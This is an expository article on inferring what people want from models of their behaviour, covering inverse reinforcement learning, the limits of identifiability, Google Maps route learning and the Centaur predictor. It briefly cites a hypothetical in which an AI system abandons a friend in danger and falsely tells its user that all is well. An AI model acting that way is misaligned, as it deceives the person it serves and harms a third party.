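# Inferring what a person wants from a probabilistic model of their behaviour

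## What is the difference between predicting a person and knowing what they want?

Preference inference means using what people do to work out what they want. Economists have inferred preferences from choices at least since Paul Samuelson's work of 1938, and AI researchers hope to use the same idea to build systems that pursue a person's aims without anyone having to write those aims down. Statistical methods are now very good at forecasting behaviour from a record of past behaviour. The difficulty is in using those forecasts to infer what the person wants.

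A behaviour model is a probability distribution over a person's actions, given what the person has observed. For example, the ranking software of the social network X estimates the probability of 15 different reactions to each candidate post, including a reply, a repost, a block and a report, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A preference specification is a statement of what the person wants, complete enough that someone could use it to rank outcomes and plans the person has never faced. The 15 probabilities fall well short of that, because a person may be likely to reply to a post that delights them or to one that infuriates them.

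Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary "smart" pantry that records what its owner eats and restocks to match. The milk never runs out, and the pantry orders samples of unfamiliar foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, which they had kept in check by buying only a few small bags. Since the owner eats whatever is in the cupboard, the pantry orders bigger bags, then more of them. Its forecasts are all correct, yet the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. Kleinberg et al. use the term "inversion problem" for any task like this, where the goal concerns a mental state that the data do not record and that must be inferred from behaviour. Another year of eating records would improve the pantry's forecasts but would not solve this problem.

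### The parts of the problem

A complete behaviour model describes a person's policy, which is the rule, possibly random, that maps each situation to an action. What the person wants can be represented by a reward function or a utility function. A reward function gives each state and action a number for how good it is in itself for the person, while a utility function gives a number to each whole history of the world. Utility functions are more flexible because two histories can end in the same state and still differ in ways people care about. For example, the world may look the same today whether someone kept a promise or never made one.

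Both forms have to be about the world, including the parts the person doesn't see. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines someone who asks an AI system to take a friend into hiding. The system could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on improving its user's life. The user might prefer what they then observe, but hardly anyone would prefer the outcome if they knew about it.

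Something has to connect wants to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model the connection as a planner, a function *p* that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π:

*p*(*R*) = π

The planner contains all of a person's rationality and irrationality. An ideally rational person's planner would return the best available policy for *R*. A real person's planner returns something worse, because people forget things, look only a few steps ahead and hold false beliefs. The error model describes these departures. A common and very simple one is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person. Someone who fits this model makes mistakes at random, but serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

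In this notation, watching a person gives information about π. Specifying their preferences requires *R*, or a utility function in its place, but nobody observes *R* or *p*.

### Values as a hidden variable

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor reduced value learning to three ingredients:

- a type of values, *V*, which fixes the form an answer can take (a single number comparing two foods, say, or a utility function over histories);
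- a prior, P(*V*), which states how plausible each candidate is before any evidence comes in;
- a likelihood, P(*A* | *V*, *O*), which gives the probability of actions *A* for a person who has values *V* and has made observations *O*.

This is a deliberate simplification, with no separate place for beliefs or memory. Bayes' rule then gives the plausibility of each candidate after someone has watched the person act:

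P(*V* | *A*, *O*) ∝ P(*A* | *V*, *O*) P(*V*)

Taylor had three uses for such a model in mind, and they place different demands on it. One is prediction. Some proposals for safe AI call for a system that imitates a person, or that takes the actions a person would approve of, and for these only the forecast matters. If values do not depend on the observations, the forecast is a sum over all the candidates:

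P(*A* | *O*) = Σ P(*A* | *V*, *O*) P(*V*)

Predicting a person's actions involves summing over *V*, which removes it from the result. Any internal variable will do if it predicts the actions correctly, however oddly it relates to what the person cares about. The second use is to build an agent that pursues the learned values, and here *V* must be right because the agent scores its plans against it. The third use is to help people understand themselves, because trying to write down a type for values shows what the type must include. For instance, people would presumably still care about things after learning that their physics was wrong, so the type must allow preferences about worlds with different physics.

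Engineers can train the forecast on data by holding back last month's choices, predicting them from the earlier ones, and adjusting the model where the predictions are wrong. They can't check *V* this way, because someone who already knew the person's values would have to supply the correct answers. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt classes values as a latent variable, one that appears in the model but never in the data. A model can predict choices well and still put the wrong number on such a variable, even if the variable is named "utility".

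Asking people what they want does not remove the need for inference, because an answer is another action, and inferring values from it also requires a likelihood. Respondents misremember, flatter themselves and sometimes do not know what they want. Kleinberg et al. still recommend asking. A company could survey a small sample of users carefully, learn how their clicks relate to their considered wishes, and apply that relation to everyone else. This is sensible and probably better than trusting clicks, but it assumes that people reveal what they want more accurately in a survey than in a feed, which click data cannot establish.

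### Cake or fruit

Suppose Alice chooses between cake and fruit after lunch every day, and picks cake 73% of the time. Let *d* be the utility of cake to Alice minus the utility of fruit. Let *h* be a habitual pull towards cake, which makes the choice more likely without making the cake any better for her. Boltzmann rationality with the pull added gives

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*d* + *h*))

The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Under this formula the log-odds of cake equal *d* + *h*. For Alice they are ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. (The unit of utility is a convention here: one unit is the difference that would produce log-odds of 1 if there were no habit.)

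Alice may prefer cake, with *d* = +1 and *h* = 0. Or she may prefer fruit, with *d* = −1, but usually choose cake out of habit, with *h* = +2. Both descriptions give a 73% probability of cake, today and on every later day. Observing ten thousand more lunches would let us estimate the sum *d* + *h* to within about 0.05, but not *d* and *h* separately.

Someone could try to help Alice by choosing her lunch. The table gives the average change in her utility per lunch, compared with letting her choose for herself.

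| What the helper serves | If Alice prefers cake (*d* = +1, *h* = 0) | If Alice prefers fruit (*d* = −1, *h* = +2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cake on 73% of days, as she would | 0 | 0 |
| Cake every day | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| Fruit every day | −0.73 | +0.73 |

The best action in one column is the worst in the other. Because the two descriptions give the observed choices equal probability, the choices don't change their relative plausibility under Bayes' rule. A helper who is undecided between them stays undecided, and all three rows then have an expected value of zero. A helper who assumes that *h* = 0 will conclude that Alice prefers cake and find that this fits the data perfectly.

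In a well-known experiment, people who often ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale, while people who seldom ate it there stopped. Researchers usually attribute this to habit, a large *h*. In *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, De Houwer (2019) points out that the regulars may have wanted the full cinema experience, which for them includes popcorn even when it tastes bad. That would be a large *d*. De Houwer grants that further studies could count against this reading. In one standard laboratory task, participants press keys to produce pictures of fruit, some of them worth points. If people keep pressing for a fruit after it loses its points, researchers infer a habit. But when De Houwer and colleagues changed the value of the points themselves, the pressing changed, which suggests that the participants had wanted points all along. Experimenters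 can only test for goals that somebody has thought of, however.

### The easy goal inference problem

These difficulties don't come only from limited data or weak algorithms. The AI researcher Paul Christiano posed a version of the problem without either limitation, which he called the "easy goal inference problem". The solver has no algorithmic limitations and has the person's complete policy, a table listing what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

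The complete policy removes sampling error, gaps in the record and the worry that people will behave differently in new circumstances, since the table already includes those circumstances. No such table could exist in practice, because even twenty yes-or-no observations in a row can produce more than a million distinct sequences. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, makes a similar assumption about data. The assumption is strong because it lets a researcher place the person in any simulated environment, with invented memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. One reader objected that someone with different memories might be a different person with different values. Shah suggested keeping the person's real memories up to the present and varying only what comes afterwards.

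Unlimited computation removes a second group of difficulties. Learning algorithms often settle on a mediocre answer because they cannot search all the alternatives, and a system may start acting on an estimate before it has converged. A solver that can check everything has neither problem. The task also uses the phrase "any reasonable" twice, so the answer need not be exact or take the form of a utility function.

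This leaves only the step from behaviour to wants. Christiano judged that problem wide open, and thought it would still be very hard if the person lived in a toy universe and made fairly simple decisions. The idealisation is also useful in practice, because a larger dataset will not fix a method that fails with the whole table of behaviour and unlimited computation.

### When the difference matters

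Many tasks don't require a system to know what a person wants. If the aim is to do a job the way a competent person does it, copying the person's policy is enough. The system needs to know what the person wants when it must do better than they do, or act in situations where they have not acted.

Doing better than a person means departing from their choices, which requires deciding which of those choices were mistakes. In Christiano's analysis, this is the role of the error model. Kleinberg et al. give two examples of mistakes that software could learn from people. Baseball umpires call strikes in a roughly oval zone, though the rule book defines a rectangle. A robot umpire trained on their calls would reproduce the oval, but anyone could correct it by checking the rule book. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. Software trained on their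 readings learns from the tired judgements as well as the fresh ones, and independent evidence of what was wrong with the patient is rarely available. Mistakes are even harder to correct when inferring values, because no rule book defines what a person values.

Recommendation feeds show what happens when a company acts on predictions alone. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a later study of 715 X users, which measured each user's values with a survey and scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale. Posts that clashed with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. This is a conflict between two kinds of behaviour,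 engaging with posts and answering surveys, and it leaves open which better reflects what users want. The Twitter audit gives a stronger reason to doubt engagement, at least for politics, because users judged the posts themselves.

Acting in situations the person has never faced is a separate problem. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that people care about much more than their actions can ever show, and calls predicting the rest from a limited sample the "value generalization problem". For example, someone may care how people live two centuries from now and never face a choice that reveals it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the same two reasons for wanting a reward function when a policy is already available, better performance and new environments, and add that people may want to interpret what the system has learned.

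Getting from a model of a person's behaviour to a specification of what they want takes several steps. The modeller has to choose the concepts in which to state the person's values, assume how those values lead to behaviour (including what errors the person makes), and calculate which values would produce the observed choices under that assumption. The modeller then has to separate what the person wants for its own sake from what they want as a means, and decide what to do when the evidence fits several answers or the person has no settled view. The modeller also has to extend the result to outcomes the person has never met.

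## How are preferences calculated from a model of someone's choices?

A modeller works backwards from a person's actions to what the person wants. The modeller puts a specific choice rule, such as Boltzmann rationality, into the likelihood of Taylor's model, and Bayes' rule then raises the probability of wants that make the observed actions likely. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward.

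*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* gives an everyday case. A colleague walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine, so they probably think highly of the café's coffee. Suppose the walk lowers the colleague's utility by 2 units, and the café's coffee is better than the office coffee by either 3 units or 1. The net gain from going is then +1 or −1. Boltzmann rationality gives a 73% chance of going if the gain is +1 and 27% if it is −1, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. If the modeller starts by treating the two possibilities as equally likely, one walk raises the probability of the 3-unit advantage to 73%. Three walks in three days raise it to 95%, and a day at the office machine would then lower it.

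The modeller had to assume both the choice rule and the penalty of 2 for the walk. If the colleague enjoys the walk, the same record could come from someone with ordinary tastes in coffee.

### Choices that have consequences

Most choices also affect what a person can do next. Modellers usually represent this with a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states *s*;
- a set of actions *a* available in each state;
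- transition probabilities *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step the person has to wait for it.

"Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next.

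The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s*, and has nothing to do with the *V* that stood for a person's values in Taylor's model. Boltzmann rationality then becomes the softmax rule:

π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/σ) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/σ)

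The sum runs over all the actions *b* available in that state. The number σ measures how noisy the choices are. When σ is close to zero the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large they choose nearly at random. The remaining piece is the value of a state:

*V*(*s*) = σ ln Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/σ)

Since *Q* depends on *V*, this equation has *V* on both sides. It is called the soft Bellman equation because the right-hand side is a smoothed version of the value of the best action. It has exactly one solution when the number of states is finite and γ is below 1. A computer can find this solution by starting from any guess for *V* and repeatedly applying the right-hand side.

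The likelihood of a candidate reward function is the product of π(*a* | *s*) over all the observed choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the computation as two nested loops. The outer loop tries different reward functions, and the inner loop solves the planning problem for each one. The inner loop takes the most computation, and much of the technical work in the field goes into avoiding it.

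Some methods use the ordinary maximum instead of the smoothed one. They model a person who chooses noisily now but plans as if all their later choices will be perfect. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the name "Boltzmann-rational" only for this version. The calculations below use the smoothed maximum.

### A two-state example

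Ben is either rested or tired, and each evening he chooses between an early night and a late one. An early night leaves him rested the next day, and a late one leaves him tired. Over 26 days, he is rested on 16 and has an early night on 8 of those. He is tired on the other 10 and has an early night on 8 of those. Let σ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

One candidate is that Ben is indifferent to everything, so all his rewards are zero and he should choose each option half the time. The table gives two other candidates.

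| Ben's state and choice | How often he chooses it in that state | "Tonight-only" reward | "Rest-seeking" reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, early night | 50% | −0.69 | −0.49 |
| Rested, late night | 50% | −0.69 | 1.31 |
| Tired, early night | 80% | −0.22 | −2.02 |
| Tired, late night | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 |

With the tonight-only reward, Ben doesn't care what time he goes to bed if he is rested, and enjoys an early night for its own sake if he is tired. With the rest-seeking reward, he would always rather stay up, and goes to bed early only so that he will be rested the next day.

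For the rest-seeking reward, the soft Bellman equation gives *V* = 2 when Ben is rested and *V* = 0 when he is tired. If he is rested, an early night is worth −0.49 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.31 and a late night is worth 1.31 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.31, so he should choose each half the time. If he is tired, an early night is worth −0.22 and a late one −1.61. The difference of 1.39 gives an 80% chance of an early night. For the tonight-only reward, *V* is zero in both states, so each action's value is its reward in the table, and the probabilities are again 50% and 80%.

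Ben's record is about 6.9 times as probable under either candidate as under indifference. A modeller who began with equal confidence in all three would now assign a probability of about 7% to indifference and 47% to each of the others. Data from many more evenings would practically rule out indifference but leave the other two equally probable, at about 50% each.

### One set of equations in two fields

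Economists developed this method before AI researchers did, under the name dynamic discrete choice. John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, introduced the standard version in 1987. In that version, the person makes no mistakes. Each option has a reward that the modeller can describe, plus a "shock", a passing influence on its appeal that the person feels but the modeller cannot see. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, then the probability that an option comes out best is exactly the softmax formula, and the expected value of the best option is exactly σ ln Σ exp(*Q*/σ).

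In maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, the modeller lists some features of behaviour, such as minutes driven and number of turns, and adds up how much of each the person accumulates. Many policies would produce the same totals. To assume as little as possible beyond the totals, the method selects the most random of these policies, the one with the highest entropy, *H* = −Σ π ln π. Solving this constrained problem gives each feature a weight, and the reward function is the weighted sum of the features. The algorithm raises a feature's weight if the person accumulates more of it than the current model predicts, and lowers it if they accumulate less. When the totals match, the policy is again a softmax whose values satisfy the soft Bellman equation, although the method assumes nothing about shocks.

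The two approaches agree because of a property of the Gumbel distribution. When a person picks a given option, its average shock is −σ ln π(*a* | *s*), which is larger for rarely chosen options because they are picked only when their shocks are large. Averaging over all the options gives −σ Σ π ln π, which is σ*H*. A person who collects rewards plus favourable shocks therefore has the same expected total as one who collects rewards plus a bonus of σ for each unit of entropy, and the same policy is best for both. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) finds the same equations in the "recursive logit" models that transport planners use for route choice.

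The same equations can describe noise that comes from mistakes or from changes in what a person wants, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose Alice, from the previous section, prefers cake by one unit and has no habit. If she chooses fruit by mistake, serving her cake every day gains her 0.27 units per lunch. But if she chooses fruit on the days when she prefers it, choosing for herself is worth ln(1 + e) = 1.31 units per lunch, compared with 1 for cake every day, so serving her cake every day leaves her 0.31 units worse off per lunch.

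Cognitive scientists use a similar calculation, called Bayesian inverse planning, to explain how people read one another. They model someone who perceives, plans and acts more or less rationally, then use Bayes' rule to work back from the person's actions to the mental states that probably caused them. The models can include false beliefs, for example when someone walks to a café they wrongly think is open. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, these models can closely match the conclusions human observers draw about a person's preferences, beliefs and habits, and about how burdensome they find different actions. This is good evidence that people do something like inverse planning, but weaker evidence that their conclusions are right, because the models are compared with what observers think rather than with what the actor wanted.

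### What the choices leave open

Even if the choice rule is exactly right and the modeller knows Ben's policy perfectly, the policy consists of only two numbers, 50% and 80%. These cannot determine the ten unknowns, which are four rewards, the noise σ, the discount factor γ, and the four probabilities that Ben himself attaches to the consequences of his choices.

Doubling every reward and doubling σ leaves the softmax formula unchanged, so we can't tell from behaviour whether someone cares a great deal but chooses erratically or cares little but chooses carefully. We can still estimate the trade-offs one person makes. As Tran and colleagues note, a route-choice model can yield the price a traveller puts on an hour, if nothing else distorts the estimates. Comparing how strongly two people want something requires a further assumption about how noisy each person's choices are.

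**Shaping.** Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives σ ln π(*a* | *s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). Writing out *Q* and rearranging,

*R*(*s*, *a*) = σ ln π(*a* | *s*) + *V*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

A modeller can use any numbers for *V*, and each choice gives a different reward function that fits the policy perfectly. Ben's two rewards came from this formula, with *V* set to 0 and 0 for one and to 2 and 0 for the other. The last two terms don't favour any plan over another, because the amount subtracted when the person arrives in a state is added back when they leave it. Andrew Ng and colleagues named this use of the two terms "potential-based reward shaping" in 1999.

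Shaping does no harm while circumstances stay the same, because all the shaped rewards rank policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard choice rules, the remaining ambiguity causes no problems in the environment where the reward was learned, but good results are not guaranteed in a new one. Suppose a medicine leaves Ben rested every day, whatever time he goes to bed. He would still have an early night on half of his rested evenings with the tonight-only reward, but on only 14% with the rest-seeking reward.

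Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues met this problem with a simulated four-legged robot. Fu's team disabled two of its legs after training. A robot trained by a method that mixes rewards with the effects of actions failed completely. With a method designed to separate the two, the robot could use the learned reward to develop a new crawling gait. The team's proof that the separation works covers only cases where each action's outcome is certain and the reward depends on the state alone.

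The calculated preferences depend on the discount factor, γ. If *V* is 2 when Ben is rested and 0 when he is tired, the formula implies that a rested Ben enjoys a late night more than an early one by 2γ, which is 1.8 units if γ is 0.9 and 1 unit if γ is 0.5. Ben would behave the same way whether he was patient and loved staying up or was less patient and only liked it.

**Beliefs.** People choose based on the consequences they expect, which may differ from the real ones. If Ben thinks his bedtime makes no difference to how he feels the next day, and he chooses early and late nights equally often when he is rested, then he enjoys them equally. A modeller who assumed that Ben knew an early night would leave him more rested, and that he valued being rested, would wrongly infer that he enjoys late nights more. Economists commonly assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match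 the true probabilities. If the reward is obvious, modellers can instead infer beliefs from choices. Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win their service games, inferred what the players believed about where to serve, and concluded that distorted beliefs explained their poor choices.

Economists often remove the shaping ambiguity by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in every state. In Ben's case, two such assumptions give solutions that fit his behaviour perfectly but differ on whether he is better off tired or rested. If a late night always has a reward of zero, the formula has a single solution, in which he is better off tired (*V* is 16.1 against 15.2) because he enjoys an early night more when he is tired. If an early night always has a reward of zero instead, he is better off rested (6.9 against 6.5).

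Some assumptions of this kind are easier to defend. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust summarise, studied readers of fiction published in instalments and gave a reward of zero to abandoning the story. This is reasonable because someone who stops reading gets nothing more from the story. The assumption also let them use a version of Fu's method for rewards that depend on actions, which the 2018 proof had excluded.

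Experiments can help too. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing someone in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences can determine their rewards up to a constant, if the modeller knows the discount factor and the person's beliefs. The medicine would be such an experiment for Ben.

### A reward function for any behaviour

The simplest numbers to use for *V* in the formula are zeros, which leave

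*R*(*s*, *a*) = σ ln π(*a* | *s*)

This reward is just the logarithm of the predicted probability, multiplied by the noise. To check that it works, suppose that *V* is zero in every state. The future then contributes nothing, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) = σ ln π(*a* | *s*). Putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

*V*(*s*) = σ ln Σ exp(ln π(*a* | *s*)) = σ ln Σ π(*a* | *s*) = σ ln 1 = 0

so the supposition was correct. The softmax rule then returns π(*a* | *s*), exactly the policy the modeller started with.

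The derivation assumes only that the person has some chance of taking each available action. Any behaviour model with that property is therefore "rational" when its own log-probabilities are taken as the rewards. A fair coin is rational for a reward of −0.69 for both heads and tails. Alice is rational for rewards of −0.31 for cake and −1.31 for fruit, which puts cake ahead by one unit, whether or not she chooses out of habit.

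So a perfect fit is not evidence that someone is rational, or that the fitted reward describes what they want. Rawat and Rust call the log-probability reward a "trivial estimator". It restates the prediction in different units and adds no information about what the person wants. It also implies that the person ignores consequences, because *V* stays at zero whatever the transitions are. Ben's tonight-only reward is the log-probability reward, which is why it predicted no change in his bedtimes when the medicine arrived.

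To test whether an inferred reward contains more than the original behaviour, researchers can change the consequences of people's actions and see whether the reward predicts their response. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, by Todd and Wolpin in 2006 and by Lee and colleagues in 2026, in which a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change. The log-probability reward would have failed this test, since it predicts no change. A model that passes has captured something about how people respond to consequences, but the test still only compares predictions with behaviour, and people can repeat their mistakes in new circumstances.

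### People who are still learning what they like

The methods so far assume a settled policy. But someone new to a streaming service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best, so their early choices are a poor guide to their tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences from seeing their choices but not how much they enjoyed them.

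One method starts from the weak assumption that the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which action the person prefers in each state by using a simple rule, which is to guess that the person's last choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always does this loses in total at most one unit more than the person does. With several states, the extra loss is at most one unit per state.

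In general, an observer can't learn more than this. The proof considers a person who takes the same action every time. They may like only that action, or they may like all the actions equally, and in both cases they have no regret. No method can distinguish these cases, so in the worst case the observer's total error about the rewards keeps growing in proportion to the number of choices. For example, if a viewer only watches thrillers, the observer can't tell whether they prefer comedies to documentaries, which would matter if thrillers became unavailable.

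An observer can infer more by assuming that the learner is Boltzmann, because a Boltzmann learner keeps choosing inferior options at rates that reflect how good they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumed that the viewer chooses by the softmax rule using their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth. If the viewer's total estimation error over *T* choices grows no faster than √*T*, then with high probability the observer's total error grows no faster than about √(*T* ln *T*), so the observer's average error per choice falls towards zero.

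The observer takes the logarithm of how often the person chooses each option and multiplies it by σ. If a viewer has picked thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%, then with σ = 1, thrillers come out 1.25 units ahead of comedies, and comedies 0.69 ahead of documentaries. This is the log-probability reward again, shifted so that its average is zero. The guarantee therefore holds only if the Boltzmann assumption is true.

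The observer also has to know σ. The bound gets looser as the rarest option gets rarer, and is about 50 times looser when that option is chosen 1% of the time than when it is chosen half the time. When there are several states, the guarantee covers the values *Q* but not the rewards *R*, so the shaping ambiguity remains.

### Route choice in Google Maps

Most of these difficulties are absent from the largest published application of IRL. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) inferred a reward function for the world's roads from trips people took using the app's navigation. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are the turns between them. They trained their largest model, which has 360 million parameters, on 110 million trips.

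*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports routes that are 16% to 24% better, meaning that the suggested route more often exactly matched the one somebody took. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% with Google's hand-tuned system to 49.6%, a relative gain of 16%. Always suggesting the fastest route would have matched 38.9%. The 24% gain is for scooters and other two-wheelers, which the team could test only in nine metropolitan areas. These are large improvements for a mature product, and the paper says that live tests with users also showed gains. But the match rate measures how well the model predicts drivers' routes, and nobody measured whether drivers were happier with their journeys.

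Several features of the problem made it tractable:

- Google already had the road map, and a turn leads to a known road, so the team did not have to estimate the transitions.
- Users type in their destination, so the model doesn't have to infer where they want to go.
- The model doesn't discount the future, which removes one of the unknowns.
- Training started from the hand-tuned system's costs, which were already sensible.
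- Google uses the learned reward on the same roads it came from. Only the destination changes between trips.

Even so, the computation took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over many machines. The team reduced the computation by assuming that drivers choose by the softmax rule for the next ten steps and take the single best route after that. This method trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL and was slightly more accurate.

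The results also show that a learned reward function can include things that aren't preferences. In the nine test areas, a simple reward based on features such as travel time and road type matched 45.5% of driving routes. Giving each road segment its own reward value raised this to 49.3%, and adding a neural network raised it to 50.3%. Some of the segment values compensated for errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google had marked a road as private because of a gate, and was sending drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly went through, so the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch of road. This produced the right route, but the reward corrected Google's error rather than reflecting any special preference for the road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect users' actual preferences.

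This hardly matters for navigation, since drivers want the corrected route, but it would matter to a city deciding whether to introduce a toll. Tran and colleagues imagine a parent who avoids a tolled road on the way to work. The parent may object to the price, have a school drop-off deadline, lack access to a car, or not know about the road. The apparent avoidance could also come from congestion or a gap in the GPS record. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit all six explanations, but they have different implications for what the parent would do, or want, if the toll changed.

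## Why does perfect prediction not settle what a person wants?

Software can now predict people's choices in many psychology experiments better than the models that psychologists built for those experiments. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which contains plain-English transcripts of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In a typical experiment, a participant is told to win as many points as possible from two slot machines, presses a key to choose one, sees the result and chooses again. The training rewarded the model only for predicting the key presses.

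The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average negative log-likelihood, a measure of error, was 0.44 per choice, against 0.56 for the specialised models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur also did well when the experiments changed. For example, it beat the specialised model on a game with three slot machines, although no game in its training data had three.

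Predicting people's choices doesn't take a large model. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on the same transcripts, and one with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before. They suggest using such models to estimate the "noise ceiling", the best possible score given that people's choices are partly random. But this only works for familiar kinds of experiment. On 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 models beat an ordinary language model with no training on human choices.

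The data are still growing. Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, along with details such as age and nationality (*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, 2026). So it's reasonable to ask what would follow if the predictions became perfect.

### What a predictor of choices represents

The instructions in Psych-101 often tell participants what to aim for. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on these instructions, using the four tasks on which it predicts people best. They deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur's accuracy fell, but it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of key presses, it still beat them on two. Liu and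 Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues.

That can't be the whole explanation for models of this kind. Oh and Gobet kept the layout of the transcripts but replaced the details of what participants saw and won with generic placeholders. Their models lost about three quarters of the information they had learned, and their predictions became worse than chance. Together, the two studies suggest that these models use what happens in an experiment but can make many of their predictions without any statement of the participant's goal.

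Other critics accept the predictions but deny that they explain anything. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that the same method could fit data no human would produce, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one well-known task and found that these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. They point out that many internal mechanisms can produce the same answers.

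Binz and colleagues show that a good predictor can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model proposed that participants count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. The team looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, and found people siding with a better expert against the majority. A weighted mixture of counting ratings and following the best expert then fitted the data as well as Centaur. The mixture improves our understanding of how people choose, but it doesn't establish whether giving weight to the majority is a mistake.

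One of the sample tasks in Psych-101 offers a choice between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, but the participant takes the certain 3. Perhaps each extra point matters less to this person than the last. If the value of points is their square root, the certain option is worth 1.73 and the gamble 1.60. Or perhaps every point matters equally, but the person treats an 80% chance as if it were 60%, which makes the gamble seem worth only 2.4 points. An assistant choosing for this person should take the certain 3 points in the first case, but the gamble in the second if treating 80% as 60% is a mistake.

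Choices between other lotteries could help to separate these explanations, given some assumptions about how people value points and weigh probabilities. Suppose those choices show that the person does treat 80% as 60%. The person could be misjudging the probability, or could be choosing that way because they really hate ending up with nothing. Centaur outputs a probability for each key, and the correct probabilities are the same in both cases.

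### Accuracy leads to imitation

Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictors of human behaviour, and asked what else people would need to control AI. Suppose a system makes decisions for someone using a perfect model of their behaviour. If it takes the action the model predicts, it is imitating the person. It might work faster or more cheaply, but its decisions would be no better than theirs. To make better decisions, it must sometimes depart from the prediction, and the prediction doesn't show where. Only an error model, which describes the person's mistakes, can show that, so Christiano calls it "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

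Oh and Gobet cite a network that Kuperwajs and colleagues trained on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of 4-in-a-row. If it predicted perfectly, it would reproduce the players' blunders at the rates they make them. A programmer could easily improve its play, because the rules define winning and a computer can check which moves give up a win. But the moves alone don't show which of them are blunders. A father who misses a winning move against his six-year-old may have overlooked it, or he may be letting her win.

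Engineers also cannot learn the error model the usual way, by adjusting it until it predicts better, because different error models can predict equally well, as they did for Alice's lunches.

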